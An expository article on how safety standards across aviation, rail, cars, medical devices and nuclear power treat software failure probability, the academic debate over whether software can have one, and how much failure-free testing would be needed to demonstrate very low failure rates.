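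The third edition of IEC 61508 should make this vocabulary clearer. IEC (2026) lists among the changes a clearer distinction between the SIL required of a function and the systematic capability achieved by the parts chosen for it. In the draft of Part 1, IEC (2025) also declines to give "a final SIL statement to a part of the safety function", so a supplier who advertises a "SIL 3 operating system" should be advertising SC 3 instead. The new edition also extends the rules for existing software to SC 3 and SC 4. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC hasn't yet published it. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and until then the 2010 edition applies.

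None of these changes gives software a failure rate of its own.

### Railways

European railway engineers use three related standards: EN 50126 for safety and reliability in general, EN 50129 for electronic signalling, and EN 50128 for software. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. EN 50126 and EN 50129 contain tables that match ranges of tolerable functional failure rates to SILs. SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour.

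However, when engineers check whether a system meets its rate under EN 50126, "only random failures are considered". They control systematic failures through the work that the SIL requires instead. The retired signalling engineer Short, in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, calls the relationship "equivocal". If systematic failures happen much more often than the tolerable rate, the system isn't as safe as it needs to be, even if the calculated rate meets the target. Railways that buy a SIL 4 system therefore reasonably expect the rate to cover all its unsafe failures.

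Electropedia's *safety integrity level* (2017), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary taken from a railway communications standard, defines a SIL as the required degree of confidence in a system "with respect to systematic failures". This makes the mismatch plainer, because the accompanying calculation leaves out systematic failures.

EN 50128, the software standard, assigns the same measures to SIL 3 and SIL 4, and likewise to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The rates for SIL 3 and SIL 4 together span a hundredfold range, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the shared measures produced a particular failure rate, they would be too strict for some SIL 3 functions or too lax for some SIL 4 ones. They are easier to read as the best practice that the committee could agree on for serious hazards.

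Short's account of how the railways adopted SILs fits that reading. The drafting groups believed that work done to SIL 4 would keep systematic failures to about the SIL 4 rate, and the industry endorsed this expert opinion during public consultation. There was far too little operating experience to check it at the time, though Short has since tried to do so with service records.

### Cars

ISO 26262 applies its target rate only to random hardware failures. The car maker calculates how often these failures would defeat a safety goal, such as "the airbag must not fire by itself", and compares the result with the target for the ASIL. Part 6 of the standard covers software, with tables of methods that ISO recommends more or less strongly at each ASIL. For instance, ASIL D is the only level at which ISO highly recommends the condition-by-condition testing that DO-178C requires at level A.

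The ISO target is easier to interpret than a SIL because it is explicitly a hardware figure, but it is also easy to read too much into it. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour corresponds to about four dangerous hardware failures a year, scattered across the fleet. That figure does not cover a software fault, which would be present in every car. If a particular date triggered the fault, all million cars could fail on the same morning.

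### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts programs into classes A, B and C. Its 2006 edition required makers to assume a 100% probability of failure wherever a software failure could cause a hazard. The 2015 amendment rewrote the classification but kept that assumption. The maker assumes that the software fails, takes account of any protection outside the software, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, the program is in class A. If not, it is in class B when the worst outcome is a minor injury, and class C when it is a serious injury or death. Stricter classes require the maker to do and document more development work.

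If an infusion pump's program could run the motor too fast, the maker assumes that it will. If a separate mechanical limiter stops the excess flow in all but one case in 10,000, the maker assesses the remaining risk, and the program may be class A. If there is no limiter and an overdose could kill, the program is class C.

This is the same cautious failure probability of 1 that an aviation analyst can put into a fault tree. It stays at 1 whether the program is good or bad, even after years of careful testing.

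The US Food and Drug Administration gave similar advice in its 2005 guidance on software in medical devices. It reasoned that traditional statistics can't supply a probability for systematic failures, so makers should assume that the failure will occur and judge the risk by its severity. The FDA replaced that guidance in 2023 and now asks for fuller documentation where a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, assessed before any risk controls are applied. The pump with the limiter could therefore be in class A under IEC 62304 and still need the fuller documentation in the United States.

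### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators let the calculation include a probability of software failure, but they limit how low it can be. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement leaves its safe range, so its target is a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷ around 1990, and the one for the proposed UK EPR, a later reactor design, needed 10⁻⁹. The EPR target is 10,000 times stricter than the lowest pfd that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single system.

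Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation limits claims about common cause failure, in which one cause disables all the redundant parts of a system at once. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles*, these claims should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. In a common position on licensing safety-critical software, a group of mostly European regulators treats any claim below one in 10,000 for a single software-based system with extreme caution.

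With a cap of 10⁻⁴, a designer cannot reach 10⁻⁷ by improving one program. The reactor needs a second system with a pfd of 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵ to reach the EPR's figure, and the two systems must fail independently. The need for independence is a strong reason to build the second system without software, or at least with quite different technology.

The cap is as much a judgement as IEC's tables are, and a poor program could fail more often than once in 10,000 demands. But an analyst who enters 10⁻⁴ for the program gets a total that covers the whole protection system, including its software, and anyone who thinks the figure is too generous can change it and recalculate.

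Littlewood and Strigini dislike fixed caps. Other writers often cite their 1993 paper as the source of a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed one. They call it "absurd" to apply the same limit to a nuclear protection program, which may be a few lines of code with no operating system, and an air traffic control system, which is a huge network. The British wording partly meets this objection, since inspectors can demand a more pessimistic figure for a complex system. It helps less with very simple systems, whose makers have little reason to collect evidence that the regulator will probably not credit.

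### The standards side by side

| Standard or practice | Does it state a target rate? | Does software count towards it? | What stands in for a software number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Probability levels for hazards, but none for software | No | Criticality index and level of rigor |
| DO-178C | No; the FAA sets rates for the aircraft's failure conditions | No | Objectives for each software level |
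| IEC 61508 | Yes, for the safety function | By definition, but not in the calculation | Techniques for each SIL, and systematic capability |
| EN 50126, 50128 and 50129 | Yes, for the function | No, only random failures | Measures for each SIL, the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, for random hardware failure, from ASIL B | No | Methods for each ASIL |
| IEC 62304 | No | Not applicable; makers assume a failure probability of 1 | Development work for classes A to C |
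| British nuclear practice | Yes, for the protection system | Yes | A claimed pfd, normally no better than a cap |

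## Can a mistake in a program have a probability of causing failure?

A British analyst who enters a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for a reactor's protection program assumes that the program has such a probability. Some safety engineers deny this. In their view, a program either contains a mistake or it doesn't, and a failure rate for code makes no more sense than one for a sum in arithmetic. If they are right, there is no failure probability for testers to estimate by counting failures.

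### Right or wrong

Suppose the program that controls the vent on the chemical tank has one fault. When the pressure jumps from normal to maximum between two readings, a subtraction overflows and the vent stays shut. This happens every time the pressure jumps that way, and the vent opens on every other overpressure. The program has not worn out, and it does not change from one overpressure to the next.

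Members of the System Safety mailing list argued about such faults in March 2015, in a thread called *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Tudor (2015), who later wrote the 2022 paper with Daniels, held that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". On this view, a program's execution isn't random even if its inputs come from a messy world. Littlewood (2015) agreed that software failures are systematic, but argued that it is uncertain when an input that triggers the fault will arrive, and therefore when the program will fail.

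Tudor then accepted that the environment is probably random, but still denied that software has a "reliability". Littlewood offered a compromise, "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair". By then they disagreed mostly about what "reliability" should apply to. The reliability of the pair is relevant to the plant's owner, who wants to know whether this program will open the vent in this plant.

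The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", and that to this extent its reliability is meaningless. But they also accepted that a program inside a larger system receives a random sequence of inputs, so its errors form a random sequence too.

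### Where the probability comes from

Ladkin and Littlewood make this precise. For each possible input, the program's output is either correct or incorrect, and nothing but the input decides which. The inputs themselves arrive with certain frequencies, which make up the operational profile. The probability of failure on demand is then:

pfd = the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that make the program fail

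If sudden jumps account for 1 in 5,000 overpressures at the plant, the vent program's pfd is 0.0002. At a plant with a more violent reaction, where they account for 1 in 50, the same program has a pfd of 0.02. At a plant where the pressure can only rise slowly, the pfd is 0, although the fault is still there. Tudor is therefore right that the number depends on the plant as well as the code. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993, noting that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

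The opposing argument infers that software failures are not random because software is deterministic. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, object that being deterministic is different from being predictable. The signalling engineer Short has pointed out that physics determines hardware failures too, and that they look random only because people don't know enough about the parts. Someone who knew every flaw in a relay and every current that would pass through it could predict when it would burn out.

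A tossed coin also obeys physics. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes an imaginary company that sells coins for tossing and has tested them indoors, in summer. A customer wants to toss them in a windy beer garden in winter. The time of day won't matter, but the wind might, so the company can vouch only for tosses made under the conditions it tested. Similarly, a program's test record supports claims only about runs under the conditions tested.

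Software still differs from hardware in that a fault, like the one in the million cars, can disable every copy at once, whereas relays burn out at different times.

### Five counterexamples

Daniels and Tudor aim their 2022 paper at the Bernoulli process, the mathematical model of repeated coin tosses. In this model each run of a program succeeds or fails, the probability of failure is the same on every run, and earlier runs have no influence on later ones. If that probability is p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is:

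1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a pfd of 0.0002, the vent program has about a 2% chance of failing at least once in 100 overpressures. Daniels and Tudor accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but they reject the assumption of a constant probability of failure and give examples in which it misleads an engineer.

In the first example, a program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A tester who stopped one run earlier would have seen no failures, even though the next run would fail. The probability of failure is 0 for 65,535 runs and then 1, and each outcome depends on how many runs came before. The example refutes the assumptions of constant probability and independence for this program. It doesn't show that the program has no probability of failure, because the program fails in one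 run out of 65,536, and someone who didn't know the counter's value could reasonably use that figure for the next run.

Ladkin replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input that calls for action, and an outcome. If a reactor's shutdown device clears all its memory after each use, the counter starts every trial at zero and the trials are alike. Ladkin agrees that the model doesn't apply if nobody resets the counter.

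The model can still apply to some programs with memory. A program that reacts when a temperature rises too fast must remember earlier readings, but engineers can treat all the readings since the last reset as a single input. Ladkin and Littlewood show that this doesn't work for an operating system, because its only plausible trial runs from start-up to shut-down, and a sequence of inputs that long will hardly ever occur twice. A client with 100 million failure-free hours in its logs would still have to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could do that.

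The second example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. This fault also has a frequency. If overpressures are equally likely on every day of a four-year cycle, a vent with this fault has an average pfd of 1 in 1,461, or about 0.0007, which is inside the SIL 3 band. But the probability of failure isn't constant, because it is 1 on leap day and 0 on all other days, and failures aren't independent, because every copy of the program fails on the same day.

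*A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) calls it a "textbook mistake" to assess such a program without sampling the dates on which it will be used. Ladkin adds that the date is an input, and that all future dates lie outside the observed profile, so the clean record never justified much confidence. Both replies are correct, but they depend on the engineer knowing that the date is an input. Ladkin reports a case where engineers missed an input. When experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area, its radar stopped working. The manufacturer had said that the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS signals.

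The third objection is that defects cluster. In a numerical library that Hopkins and Hatton analysed, about 80% of the components had no known defect. If a program has ten components and ten defects, Daniels and Tudor would expect two components to contain all ten. Ladkin can't see how this bears on the Bernoulli model, and it barely does for a program that is no longer being changed. The pfd depends on how often inputs reach the defects, wherever they are, so clustering doesn't refute the existence of a constant failure probability. It matters more to assessors, who should become much more suspicious of a component after finding one defect in it.

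Daniels and Tudor also worry about hidden modes, such as the flight simulator that a particular series of keystrokes opened in Microsoft Excel 97. Statistically, these keystrokes are another input that makes the program fail, and the ordinary models cover them if users hit on them by accident at a steady rate. An attacker who plants a trigger and chooses when to use it is harder to model, because the trigger's past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency. Ladkin accepts that modelling is difficult when triggers don't arrive randomly.

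The last example compares a million copies of a program that each run for an hour with one copy that runs for a million hours, or about 114 years. The total running time is the same, but Daniels and Tudor deny that anyone can tell from the million short runs whether the program will last two hours. Ladkin considers the two experiments practically equivalent if a million trials replace the million hours. This is true of a program that resets between trials, but not of one that gradually fills its memory and crashes after 30 hours, since all of the short runs would miss the crash. The objection is therefore valid against a constant hourly failure rate. The program still has a probability of surviving a 40-hour mission, and testers can estimate it by running 40-hour missions.

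Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability isn't constant, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of a mission, which takes even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite an extensive literature of models that don't need a constant probability. They also defend the simple model for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands and one outcome is unlikely to influence the next. Daniels and Tudor concede that the assumption of a constant probability may hold for a software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

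Combat software is a less promising case. On the mailing list Douglas Jensen, who had worked for decades on military systems, objected that failures in battle are irregular, interdependent and partly caused by the enemy, and that modelling them as random is generally infeasible. Littlewood answered that a random process is simply one that is "uncertain in time", and that failures can follow a simple pattern even when the system doesn't. He had modelled a program whose unreliable parts pass control to one another. If control passes between the parts much more often than they fail, the whole program's failures approximate a Poisson process, the continuous-time version of coin tossing. Littlewood didn't claim that this result applies to combat. Calling the failures random also doesn't give an engineer their frequencies, and an enemy who adapts will change those frequencies.

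Ian Broster of Rapita Systems described PROXIMA, a European project whose engineers deliberately randomize the low-level timing of complex processors so that they can calculate the probability of a missed deadline. Kästner (2015), replying in the same thread, would rather choose a predictable processor and prove that the program always finishes in time.

### Chance in the world and doubt in the assessor

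This dispute involves two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows when the next sudden jump in pressure will come, and studying the program won't change that. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. An assessor may also not know whether the program has the overflow fault. This uncertainty is epistemic, and reading the code could remove it.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the vent program has no fault that matters, and thinks that if it does have one, it will fail in 1 overpressure out of 100. For the next overpressure, the assessor's probability of failure is:

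0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The program's own pfd, however, is either 0 or 0.01, and the assessor doesn't know which. A program whose pfd really was 0.001 would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 overpressures. For this assessor the chance is only 10%, because a sound program would never fail and a faulty one almost certainly would. Installing the program in a hundred plants doesn't average out the doubt, since the copies are either all sound or all faulty.

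A mechanical engineer who is told that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0 has a description of the program but still doesn't know how far to rely on it. In a mailing-list message headed *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, Ladkin (2022) complained that Daniels and Tudor never mention confidence. A statistician who says a program is 1% likely to fail also says how confident one may be in that figure.

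Ladkin goes further and treats every probability as people's interpretation of a situation. Ladkin quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who thinks probability may not exist outside subatomic physics. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini likewise prefer the Bayesian approach, in which a probability measures how strongly an observer believes something and changes with the evidence, so two assessors with different information can reasonably give the same program different probabilities of failure. They still can't choose any number they like, because the program's record of successes and failures will be evidence against a bad one.

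### Whether to insist on a number

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) start from the premise that exempting software from numerical requirements is unreasonable where engineers treat other risks numerically. If aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure came from an analysis of the risk to passengers, they argue, it would have to cover every cause of a catastrophe, including design mistakes, because the harm to passengers is the same whatever the cause.

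Their opponents fear false precision. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners whom they respected thought it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults, and saw the demand for them as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". On the mailing list, Tudor blamed this way of thinking for costs to industry and taxpayers and for holding back the British nuclear sector. Tudor wanted software reliability removed from IEC 61508, or at least a clear disclaimer.

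The analyst who copies 10⁻⁹ from a vendor's table shows that the danger is real, but that analyst's mistake was to use a number without evidence, and a proper statistical argument would have exposed it. Littlewood and Strigini say one benefit of probabilistic reasoning is that it sometimes shows how little reason there is for confidence. They also object that critics of numbers tend to reason statistically anyway. Daniels and Tudor, for example, defend DO-178C by citing almost 30 years of service experience.

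Refusing to give software a probability of failure also has drawbacks. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors contain software that its engineers wrote before IEC 61508 existed and that hasn't failed in decades. As Ladkin reads the standard, the company would have to rewrite the program before using it in a new safety-critical application, which would replace a program that has a long, good record with one that has no record. The alternative is to use the old program's record as evidence that it is reliable, which requires statistics.

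Some targets are also modest enough to check. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B needed only a pfd no worse than 10⁻³, because a hard-wired secondary system and other protections backed it up. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 reply, statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

### What the US nuclear regulator concluded

Nuclear engineers have a practical reason to settle the matter. A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the chains of events that could damage a reactor, and if a chain passes through a digital system, engineers need a probability for that step. The first of the three choices that the National Academies' *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) gives analysts is to estimate a probability for the whole digital system, software included, from the best available data and random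 tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later released a workshop report titled *Transmittal of Report on Workshop on Philosophical Basis for Incorporating Software Failures* (2009). According to slides that the NRC holds, an international working group generally agreed around the same time that risk assessments need to account for software failures and that data on their probabilities are scarce.

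Since then, the NRC's research has treated software failure as having a probability and looked for ways to estimate it. For the NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), Brookhaven National Laboratory judged the known methods by ten criteria, such as whether a method considers the software's operating conditions. It chose two to try on a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. One runs the program on inputs from the risk assessment's accident scenarios, which supply an operational profile. The other estimates how many defects remain from the quality of the development work.

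The second method still has to turn a number of defects into a failure rate. According to the NRC's minutes, an advisory subcommittee was sceptical that experts could do this. Their scepticism fits Ladkin and Littlewood's definition, because a count of defects doesn't include how often the inputs that trigger them occur. Ten rarely triggered defects could produce a lower pfd than one that is triggered often.

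In 2013 the NRC recognized no consensus method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems. It licensed these systems on deterministic criteria, meaning engineering requirements that a design either meets or doesn't, and relied heavily on expert judgement to apply the criteria. It stressed that its risk modelling and its licensing served very different purposes, so a method that suited one might not suit the other. The staff would consider writing guidance on using software reliability estimates in regulatory decisions only if they found modelling software reliability practical and useful.

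## How much testing would show a very low failure rate?

If a program has a failure probability, testers can try to measure it by running the program under realistic conditions and counting failures. For a good safety program, the count will usually be zero. But a program that fails once in 10,000 hours will probably pass a 1,000-hour test, and so will one that fails once in a billion hours. A test with no failures therefore gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how long the test lasted.

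### The failure-free bound

Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, an assumption that suits some programs better than others. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If it fails once in 1,000 hours on average, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours and a 5% chance of surviving 3,000. So when a program does survive 3,000 hours, either it fails less than once in 1,000 hours or the testers have seen something that had at most a 5% chance of happening. They can then claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. For any confidence C, the failure-free time they need is:

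t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ target rate

The failure-free test time needed is about 3 divided by the target failure rate for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by that rate for 99%. For functions that act on demand, the same formula gives the number of failure-free demands needed, with the target probability of failure on demand (pfd) in place of the rate.

The vent on the chemical tank has a required pfd of 0.0005, so it would have to open in 6,000 consecutive overpressures to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. The plant has one overpressure every ten years, so this would take 60,000 years. But testers can also feed simulated pressure readings to the program. The program's share of the target is 0.0001, which requires 30,000 simulated overpressures without a failure. At ten seconds each, these tests would take about three and a half days.

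The 95% means that programs that miss the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. But a program that only just meets the target would also fail the test 19 times in 20, so its supplier should expect to see a failure before the test is over. A program must be nearly 30 times better than its target to have a 90% chance of passing.

### Hours and demands for each SIL

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the part of the standard that describes techniques, applies this formula to existing software. Daniels and Tudor reprint its table of the failure-free history needed for each SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood give figures ten times smaller. The two differ because a SIL is a band: Annex D uses the strict end, and Ladkin and Littlewood the lenient end. At 95% confidence they compare as follows:

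| SIL | Demands, lenient end | Demands, strict end (Annex D) | Hours, lenient end | Hours, strict end (Annex D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300 million | 3 billion |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | 300 million |
| 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 300,000 | 3 million |

Each entry for 99% confidence is about one and a half times the entry for 95%. The copy of the table in Daniels and Tudor has an apparent misprint at SIL 1, where it gives 460,000 hours for 99% confidence but 3 million for 95%. Higher confidence requires more testing, and the formula gives 4.6 million hours for 99%.

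Testing to the lenient end of a band is enough to claim that a function falls somewhere in it. An engineer with a particular target should use that target in the formula instead. For the vent, this gives 6,000 demands, twice the lenient figure for SIL 3 and a fifth of the strict one.

A patient test team could complete the tests in the demand columns, but not most of those in the hour columns. At SIL 4, 300 million hours of testing would take one copy of the software about 34,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 airliners would need 90 years to fly that many hours, and 900 years to support aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A million cars driving 400 hours a year would reach 300 million hours in nine months, but people would be riding in them during the test.

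### What has to be true of the test

The formula is so simple that people are tempted to apply it to any large number of hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, reports hearing of developers who took their figures from Annex D and told assessors to approve the software, even when it had been through many versions. Hours run by an old version support the new one only if the developers can show that the changes don't matter. Daniels and Tudor would also restrict the claim to the hardware used in the test.

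Annex D lets developers count operating experience if the operational profile in the new use is "similar" to the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that it must be identical. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a rare combination of inputs. The combination never came up in normal service, so the record shows no failures. If it arrives in one demand out of 1,000 at the next plant, the program will have a pfd of at least 0.001 there, even after 300,000 successful demands elsewhere. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost in much this way. In a 2016 talk on his work with Littlewood, Ladkin recalled that one input took values outside previous experience, and all the software's channels raised the same error at once, which nobody had planned for.

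The test inputs must also follow the operational profile that the program will meet in service, because its pfd depends on that profile. Sudden jumps in pressure, which trigger the vent program's overflow fault, make up 1 in 5,000 real overpressures. Testers who try every kind of pressure curve equally often might make them 1 in 10. They would find the fault within minutes, but the 10% failure rate in their tests would be 500 times the real pfd of 0.0002. The inputs needn't be uniformly distributed, though people disagree about this. The safety consultancy exida, in *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, takes Annex D's figures to require uniform inputs, and found in simulations that the stated confidence levels didn't hold without them. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, mentions reliability experts who gave wrong answers about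 which input distributions the figures cover. Annex D adds to the confusion by including another method, for checking that a program handles its thresholds accurately, which does require uniform inputs.

Someone also has to notice every failure. If the vent stays shut while an operator is relieving the pressure by hand, the log will probably record no failure. If a log records only half of all failures, it supports a limit twice as high as the formula gives. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect failure detection, including detection of failures that other faults hide, which is a hard condition for old service records to meet.

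### After one failure, or one change

Daniels and Tudor write that testers must start again after a single failure. If the program is left unchanged, however, they can continue the test and extend it, using formulas from Littlewood and Strigini that allow for failures. With no prior knowledge of the program, one failure raises the required time from 3 divided by the target rate to about 4.7 divided by that rate. The vent would then need about 9,500 overpressures with one failure among them, rather than 6,000 with none.

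But hardly anyone would leave a known fault in a safety program. Fixing it produces a new program, and the fix may have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without a failure. Daniels and Tudor compare 10,000 hours of testing that found no defects with 10,000 hours in which testers found and fixed ten. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second one to show more.

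### A rewritten annex

In the 2016 talk, Ladkin complained that Annex D, which hadn't changed since 1997, mixes up the models for demands and for continuous operation. Ladkin also called it "woefully misleading" to recommend the approach for operating systems and compilers, as the annex does. In the third edition of the standard, IEC has revised the annex, with new wording, explanations and examples about software proven in use.

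Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reports being heavily involved in rewriting the annex and fairly happy with the result. Almost everyone agreed that the annex still wasn't enough, but they disagreed about what to add, and two other engineers were considering a separate document. Jones (2022) objected in the same thread that "we know practically nothing about the reliability of software", because so few researchers do experiments on it. Jones wanted more work like that of Nagel and Skrivan, who ran programs repeatedly in the early 1980s and measured how often they failed after each fix.

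### One in a billion over ten hours

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought these systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

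Even this understates the problem, because testing only for the average time to one failure doesn't give useful confidence. Showing the target rate with 95% confidence takes three times as long without a failure, or 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also looked at tests that end with the first failure. If testers set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, they will have a more than 50% chance of accepting a system that fails ten times too often.

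Their target is ten times stricter than aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour. To demonstrate aviation's figure, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 34 years without a failure or a change to the software.

### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

Programs usually get better as testers find bugs and programmers fix them. Reliability growth modelling tries to extrapolate from that improvement. Butler and Finelli applied it to six of Nagel and Skrivan's programs. Program A1 failed on 98% of its inputs after one fix, 0.26% after three and 0.077% after six. On the fitted trend, each fix removes about three quarters of the remaining failure probability.

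A control program that handles ten inputs a second will handle 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To meet the one-in-a-billion target, it may fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. If A1's trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would show itself only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and at a tenth of a second per input, finding that bug alone would take 340,000 years. The other programs come out much the same:

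| Program | Bugs to remove | Years to find the last one |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 23 | 340,000 |
| B1 | 25 | 330,000 |
| A2 | 17 | 150,000 |
| B2 | 9 | 45,000 |
| A3 | 58 | 680,000 |
| B3 | 25 | 530,000 |

Extrapolation saves so little time because the last bug that must be removed causes failures nearly as rarely as the target requires. For A1, that bug causes failures only about three times as often as the target allows, so extrapolation shortens a wait of more than a million years by roughly a factor of three.

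Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at different stages of debugging:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

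The test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so the remaining faults are rarer and fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. There is also evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because a fix becomes as likely to add a fault as to remove one.

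Littlewood and Strigini thought growth models could still often give accurate predictions for modest targets, as long as the tests resembled real use and somebody checked the model's earlier predictions against what happened next.

### Functions that seldom act

The numbers look far better for a function that acts rarely and is quick to test. A target per hour or per mission allows a certain number of failures in a given time, but testing uses up inputs. The fewer inputs the function handles in service, the more often it may fail on each one. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion target if each test takes a tenth of a second:

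| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warned against reading too much into the lower rows. Nobody can choose how often a flight control system has to act, and slower systems usually do more work on each input, so testing them on one input is unlikely to take only a tenth of a second. The testers also have to decide whether each answer was right. That is easy for the vent, which either opened in time or didn't, but for a program that steers an aircraft through turbulence, checking the answer can take longer than producing it.

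Slow inputs also shorten the testing that growth models require, but it still takes too long to be practical. For a system with one input a minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real time, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug in each of the six programs would take between 19 and 66 years.

Emergency shutdown for a reactor is the easiest case to test, because the system acts less than once a year and often has a modest reliability target. Sizewell B's primary protection system needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. Showing that with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 test demands without a failure.

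### What an assessor believed beforehand

An assessor usually knows something about a program before the test. For example, the developers may be experienced and the design simple. Ignoring this knowledge would be wasteful, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out how much it can help.

They begin with an assessor who has no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. A failure-free run of t₀ hours makes the high rates less believable, since a program with a high rate would probably have failed. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives a simple result:

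chance of surviving a further t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. The assessor would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more. The same starting point gives the failure-free bound, so for this assessor 95% confidence is a 95% probability that the program meets its target.

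Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. So they asked what an assessor would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the program had a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give it a 46% chance, and in another, 49.9%. In both cases, the test adds very little to the assessor's confidence.

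That prior belief also needs evidence. Suppose a development method has met its reliability target in each of n projects, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next program still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. They considered even this estimate optimistic, because no two projects are quite alike and there is rarely good evidence that the earlier programs met such a target.

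### Three programs and a vote

Engineers have tried to use redundancy in software, as they do with duplicate valves on the vent. In N-version programming, N teams each write a different program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one run in a million and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 runs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run a second, this is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Testers could then check the individual programs in a few weeks instead of testing the combination for 10,000 years.

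That calculation depends entirely on independence. Without it, Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of them. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs. The actual number was so much larger that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and later experiments by other researchers supported this conclusion.

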